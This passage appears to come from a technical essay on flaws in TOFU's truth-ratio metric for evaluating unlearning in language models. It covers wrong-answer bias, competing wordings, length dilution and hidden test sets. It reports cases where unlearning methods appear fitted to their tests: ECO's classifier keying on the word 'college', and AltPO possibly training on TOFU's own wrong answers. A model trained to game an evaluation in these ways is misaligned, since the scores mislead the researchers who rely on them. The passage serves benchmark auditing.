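| **R** | 1.13 | **R** | 0.50 |

The model seems not to know the answer when the wrong answers are common genres, but when they are unlikely ones, it has the same R as the model in the first worked example, which had been trained on the fact.

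Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of difference with real facts. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, they tested whether a model can use facts it learned in English when it works in Persian. They removed certain facts from a Persian text, then continued training a 572-million-parameter English model on it. They then compared each correct answer with four wrong ones by length-normalised log-probability, averaged over five sentence patterns.

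Oji and colleagues use two sets of wrong answers for each of their 500 facts. In the hard set, the wrong answers for an Iranian's birthplace are other major Iranian cities, and those for a country's capital include its largest other city. In the random set, they are correct answers to other questions of the same kind, so Berlin might be offered as an Iranian's birthplace. The models appeared to know substantially more when tested with the random set. Oji and colleagues attribute this to shallow cues, such as the link between a Persian name and Iranian cities.

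They count how often the correct answer comes first rather than computing a ratio, but the same cue would lower R. For a TOFU author with a Japanese name, wrong birthplaces such as Oslo and Lima would make an untrained model seem to have been trained on the answer, while Osaka and Kyoto would not. Well-matched wrong answers therefore bring an untrained model's ratio closer to 1, though they remove only the clues their writer thought of.

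Comparing the unlearned model with a retain model removes part of the problem, since both are scored on the same wrong answers. If training on the fact raised the probability of the true answer from 0.30 to 0.60 and changed nothing else, it would halve R with either set of wrong answers in the table. But training and unlearning also change the probabilities of the wrong answers. If unlearning makes the model switch from historical fiction to romance, only the set of common genres will reflect the switch.

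Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured how much noise wrong options can add. They tested five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and checked how closely each question's score correlated with training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the log-probability of the correct answer, but for only 40% when it was the correct answer's probability divided by the total for all the options. OpenUnlearning's T is a similar share, so it can also rise or fall when the probabilities of a few wrong answers change.

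### Competition between wordings

A model has to divide the probability of an answer among all the ways of wording it. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which GPT-3 is asked for the most populous nation in North America. GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but it gave "U.S. of A." a lower one. The model had the same knowledge in both cases, but "U.S. of A." is a less common wording.

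This could affect TOFU's paraphrases. The model learned during fine-tuning that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's father was a florist. Suppose a paraphrase used "flower seller" instead. A model that has learned the fact well might give "florist" a probability of 0.95 at that point in the sentence, "baker" 0.01 and "flower seller" 0.005. The wrong answer, "baker", would then be twice as likely as the correct paraphrase, and R would be above 1.

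The wrong answers copy the paraphrase's pattern, so the effects of competing wordings for the rest of the sentence mostly cancel. The Montenegro paraphrase also keeps the words "Historical Fiction", which avoids competition between wordings of the fact itself. However, reusing those words makes the paraphrase a weaker test of whether the fact survives in other words. An unlearning method could suppress the phrase "Historical Fiction" while the model could still readily call Montenegro a writer of novels set in the past.

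Holtzman and colleagues correct for popularity by dividing each answer's probability by its probability after a generic prompt for the same task. For Montenegro, the generic prompt could ask about the genre of an unnamed author. If the untrained model in the table treats Montenegro like any other author, each genre has the same probability under both prompts, so every corrected value is 1, and R is 1 with either set of wrong answers. The correction would not remove the effect of clues in the author's name.

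The correction does not always help. With the largest GPT-3 model, it raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, another science benchmark, from 33.2% to 58.0%. On HellaSwag, where the model chooses how a passage continues, it lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 53.5%, while ordinary length normalisation raised it to 77.2%.

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) found in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that the correction improved accuracy when the prompt did not list the options, but generally reduced it for models that benefited from seeing them. The prompts used to compute a truth ratio never list the options, which is the setting where the correction helped.

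They also worked out when competition between wordings cannot change which option comes first. If the options have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.35, only 0.10 is left for all other wordings. Even with all of that added, the second option would reach only 0.45.

This guarantee doesn't help with TOFU's long answers. In the first Montenegro example, the paraphrase scores 0.80 per token. If all the answers have ten tokens, the whole paraphrase has a probability of 0.107, and the five wrong answers together add only about 0.0015. The model assigns the remaining 0.89 to other replies, far more than the gap of 0.106 between the top two answers. These replies could include many other ways of saying "romance".

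### How shared wording dilutes the ratio

Suppose all the answers have n tokens and differ in only one, and the model gives the shared tokens the same probability in every answer. The shared tokens cancel, but the nth root still applies to the token that differs:

R = (probability of the wrong token ÷ probability of the right token)^(1/n)

In the earlier ten-token example, the model preferred the true token by 90 to 1 and R was 0.64. The same preference gives very different values of R in answers of other lengths:

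| Tokens in the answer | R |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 0.80 |
| 30 | 0.86 |
| 50 | 0.91 |

A 30-token answer would match the ten-token answer's 0.64 only if the right token were 729,000 (90 cubed) times as likely as the wrong one.

TOFU's answers vary a lot in length. The recorded answer about Montenegro's genre has ten words, while the answer about what comes next for Raven Marais, another invented author, has 39, including the remark that "specific plans are often kept under wraps".

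Dilution can also change forget quality when answers differ in length. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses only the order of the ratios. Taking the same root of every ratio preserves that order, but taking different roots for different lengths can change it. Suppose a model trained on the facts gives every true token 90 times the probability of its false alternative, and a retain model gives it 5 times the probability because of clues in the questions. Half the answers have ten tokens and half have thirty.

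| Model | R on short answers | R on long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the facts | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Retain model | 0.85 | 0.95 |

The two models' ratios do not overlap on the tokens alone, so D is 1. After dilution, the trained model's long answers score slightly higher than the retain model's short ones, and D falls to 0.5. An evaluator could avoid this by testing short and long answers separately, though each group would then have fewer questions.

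### Scoring only the words that carry the fact

As a standard practice, exam writers move any phrase that all the options share into the question. *Experiences and Lessons Learned Creating and Validating Concept Inventories for Cybersecurity* (2020) includes this rule in its account of how researchers wrote multiple-choice tests. An evaluator could likewise treat "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is" as part of the prompt and score only the genre. With probabilities of 0.9 for the correct genre and 0.01 for a wrong one, R would be 0.011 regardless of sentence length.

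The evaluator then has to decide how to handle genres of different lengths. Suppose the true genre is "Historical Fiction" and the wrong one is "Romance". "Historical" and "Romance" each have probability 0.01, and "Fiction" follows "Historical" with probability 0.99, so the full names are almost equally likely, at 0.0099 and 0.01. Taking the square root for the two-token genre raises its probability to 0.0995, so R becomes 0.10 and the true genre appears ten times as likely as the wrong one. Multiplying the token probabilities without taking a root gives a sensible R of 1.01.

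This distortion is much smaller in the full sentence, where R is 0.95 with eight shared tokens at 0.95 each. The shared wording hides both real preferences and errors caused by length normalisation.

The evaluator can use the raw probability of each whole answer to remove dilution without marking any tokens. Identical openings cancel in the ratio, and without the nth root they don't dilute the differences between the remaining tokens. However, longer names and book titles are at a disadvantage again. A retain model tested on the same answers would share much of that disadvantage, so raw ratios are more useful for comparing models than as standalone scores.

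Scoring only part of the sentence also loses information when the fact comes early. In "Her father, a florist, taught her the names of plants", changing "florist" to "baker" makes the ending less likely. A score for the job alone would miss this part of the model's preference for the true version. In some answers, it is also unclear which words to score. The reply about Raven Marais's future mentions experimentation, film and an interest in various cultures, and readers could disagree about which of these is the fact.

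The undiluted ratios also vary much more than the diluted ones. If a token has probability 0.0001 instead of 0.01, R changes by a factor of 100, but the diluted ratio for a 30-token answer changes by only 14%. Averaging log R over the questions would limit the influence of these extremes.

### Faults to look for in TOFU's wrong answers

Maini and colleagues asked GPT-4 for wrong answers that follow the paraphrase's sentence pattern and are factually incorrect. An answer can meet both requirements and still be implausible, partly true or much longer than the paraphrase.

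The wrong answer given for Montenegro, "Romance", is plausible but not perfectly matched to the true answer, since it has one word instead of two. The genres also overlap, because a historical romance belongs to both, so "Romance" is clearly false only because the paraphrase includes the word "primary".

When an answer contains several facts, a wrong version may change only some of them. The recorded answer about Al-Kuwaiti's parents, for example, gives two jobs. Suppose the answer has 20 tokens, each job takes one token, and the model gives each true job 90 times the probability of its false replacement. R is 0.64 if both jobs are wrong and 0.80 if only one is. The same model therefore appears to know less when the wrong answer leaves one job unchanged.

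The Raven Marais answer has the opposite problem, because it is so vague that an altered version might be just as true. Changing "various cultural perspectives" to "different historical periods" would give another remark that fits almost any author. A ratio near 1 on such a question is weak evidence of forgetting.

No published audit appears to measure how common these faults are. The 10% forget set has 2,000 wrong answers, few enough for people to read. They could mark each answer as false, partly true or unclear, and an evaluator could compare its token count with the paraphrase's.

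Educational testing offers a way to measure how plausible a wrong answer is. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) cites a common guideline that each wrong option should be chosen by about 5% of test-takers, unless the question is so easy that more than 90% answer correctly. For TOFU, models that were never trained on the fictional authors could stand in for the test-takers. A wrong answer that gets almost no probability from any of these models is too weak to be a useful comparison.

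*KNIGHT* (2026), which generates multiple-choice questions from a knowledge graph, measures how strongly the options compete by the entropy of a fixed model's choices. Its simplest method of writing questions produced entropy near zero and 100% accuracy, so the wrong options hardly competed. Adding retrieved text and facts from the graph raised the entropy and lowered the accuracy. On TOFU, the fixed model would have to be one not trained on the facts, because a model trained on them would have low entropy even with good wrong answers.

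### Replacing one wrong option

Thaker and colleagues showed that changing a single wrong option can change the assessment of an unlearned model. They used WMDP, a benchmark for removing knowledge that could help someone make weapons or launch cyberattacks. It uses questions from MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, to check what other knowledge a model has kept. In each of these harmless questions, the researchers replaced one randomly chosen wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the unlearning data. They first removed questions containing "EXCEPT" or "NOT", where the new option might have been correct.

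The right answer was still on the list, so a model that had lost only dangerous knowledge should have done at least as well as before. The original model, Zephyr-7B, generally did better, presumably because a virus is easy to rule out in a question about something else. After unlearning with RMU, the model's accuracy on MMLU fell by 28 points, to nearly random guessing. A model trained with a version of RMU that adds training against attacks did worse than random in every category tested.

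This is probably because RMU scrambles the model's internal representations when the unwanted topic appears. In a multiple-choice test, the model reads all the options before it answers, so one phrase can disrupt how it processes the whole question.

The result does not carry over directly to truth ratios, because TOFU presents each answer to the model separately. A wrong answer that mentions forgotten material would distort the score in the other direction. Suppose a question about a retained author has a paraphrase with probability 0.80 and five wrong answers with probability 0.40 each, so R is 0.5. If one wrong answer names a forgotten author and unlearning reduces its probability to almost zero, the average for the wrong answers falls to 0.32 and R to 0.4. TOFU's score for retained data, 1 − R, rises from 0.5 to 0.6, although the model has learned nothing about the retained author. Searching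 the wrong answers for forgotten names and book titles would reveal such cases.

### Training on plausible wrong answers

Some unlearning methods train on sentences similar to those the truth ratio scores. AltPO (Mekala et al.) gives the model a forget-set question with its recorded answer and asks for a plausible reply with different facts. Training then makes the invented replies more likely and the recorded answer less likely. GPT-4 wrote TOFU's wrong answers in response to a similar request, so AltPO's invented replies may overlap with them.

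If AltPO happens to train on "Romance", it directly raises the numerator of Montenegro's truth ratio. In the first worked example, raising the probability of "Romance" from 0.50 to 0.90 would raise R from 0.5 to 0.6, even if the probability of the truth stayed at 0.80. An evaluator who wants a high R would count this as progress.

#### The case that AltPO imitates a retain model

A retain model also makes things up. The one that called Abilov a historical novelist gave a fluent, specific wrong answer, which is the kind of answer AltPO teaches. Mekala and colleagues argue that methods such as NPO give the model no guidance on what to say in place of the forgotten answer, so it often produces nonsense. Training on several invented replies provides that guidance and avoids making the model certain of one falsehood.

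AltPO's replies support this argument because they stayed mostly coherent when NPO's did not, and the judge rated them without using TOFU's wrong answers. Training a model only to score well on six fixed sentences would not teach it to write sensible replies of its own.

AltPO imitates a retain model imperfectly, because its invented replies are supposed to differ from the truth, while a retain model might guess it. If a retain model would name historical fiction as Montenegro's genre 30% of the time, an accurate imitation would too, but the invented replies should never contain that answer. AltPO therefore pushes the model away from true answers that anyone could guess. Mekala and colleagues suggest that a model never trained on the forget set would be ideal for writing the replies, because it could not leak the facts. If it were given the question without the recorded answer, it would also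 guess correctly at the natural rate.

#### The case that AltPO trains to the test

AltPO's best-known success is its forget quality, a score that depends on TOFU's own wrong answers. On OpenUnlearning's privacy score, which uses no wrong answers, AltPO came far below SimNPO. AltPO may therefore resemble a retain model in fewer respects than its forget quality implies. However, the tuning in that comparison rewarded strong forgetting, which could have pushed AltPO past the retain model.

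Thaker and colleagues found a clear case of a method fitted to its test. The method, ECO, uses a classifier to decide whether a question is about forgotten material. On WMDP, the classifier had learned to rely on the word "college", which appeared in an introductory phrase that the testing software added to many harmless questions. When the researchers removed the phrase, the classifier's accuracy dropped to 37%, worse than chance. AltPO does not depend on an accidental cue like this, and nobody has shown that it was exposed to TOFU's wrong answers.

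An evaluator could distinguish between the two explanations by comparing questions about genres with questions about book titles. There are only a few common genres, so AltPO's training replies and TOFU's wrong answers will often name the same one, but they will rarely contain the same invented title. If AltPO matches the retain model on genres but not on titles, its forget quality probably comes partly from this overlap. If it matches equally well on both, its imitation of the retain model is more convincing.

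### Checking the score against other wrong answers

The most direct safeguard is a second set of wrong answers that developers cannot see, which the benchmark's organisers could use to score the models that researchers submit. Zotos and colleagues similarly used two unpublished sets of exam questions so that the language models in their study could not have learned the original wrong options. Thaker and colleagues recommend hidden questions in new formats, which would also detect methods that fit the wording of the questions.

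A single hidden set of wrong answers could have its own bias, so several are better. Using a different language model to write each set may not make them independent. Zotos and colleagues cite research that found language models reply very similarly to open-ended requests, both within and across model families, and many models would probably suggest "Romance" as an alternative genre. Using different methods would be safer. People could write one set, another could come from retain models' own guesses, and a third could use the attributes of TOFU's other fictitious authors.

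If the dataset's designers assigned genres without regard to the authors' names, true genres and those borrowed from other authors come from the same pool. A model without the facts should then favour neither overall, so its log ratio should average about 0 across many questions, provided the evaluator compares the probabilities of the genres alone and doesn't normalise them for length. Birthplaces need more care because an author's name can suggest where they were born. The evaluator could borrow birthplaces only from authors with the same national background, much as Oji and colleagues used other Iranian cities in their hard set.

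Comparing two models on the 10% forget set requires scoring 4,000 more sentences for each new set of five wrong answers per question. This takes far less computing than training another retain model.

The evaluator should then report the result for every set. Suppose an unlearned model differs from the retain model by D = 0.06, 0.09 and 0.19 on three sets of wrong answers for the same 200 questions. The p-values are about 0.86, 0.39 and 0.0015, so the model passes twice and clearly fails once. Averaging the p-values gives 0.42, which looks like a clear pass. If all three values of D are published, readers can see that the third result is different and look for the reason, which might be that only the third set had plausible wrong answers.

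Even with TOFU's existing answers, an evaluator can leave out one wrong answer at a time and recompute R. In the first Montenegro example, R stays between 0.47 and 0.53. If one wrong answer had probability 0.90 and the other four had 0.20, R would be 0.25 after leaving out the likely one and 0.47 after leaving out any one of the others. A range that wide means the question's score depends mainly on one wrong answer. The evaluator doesn't have to score the answers again, but this check can't reveal a bias that all five wrong answers share.
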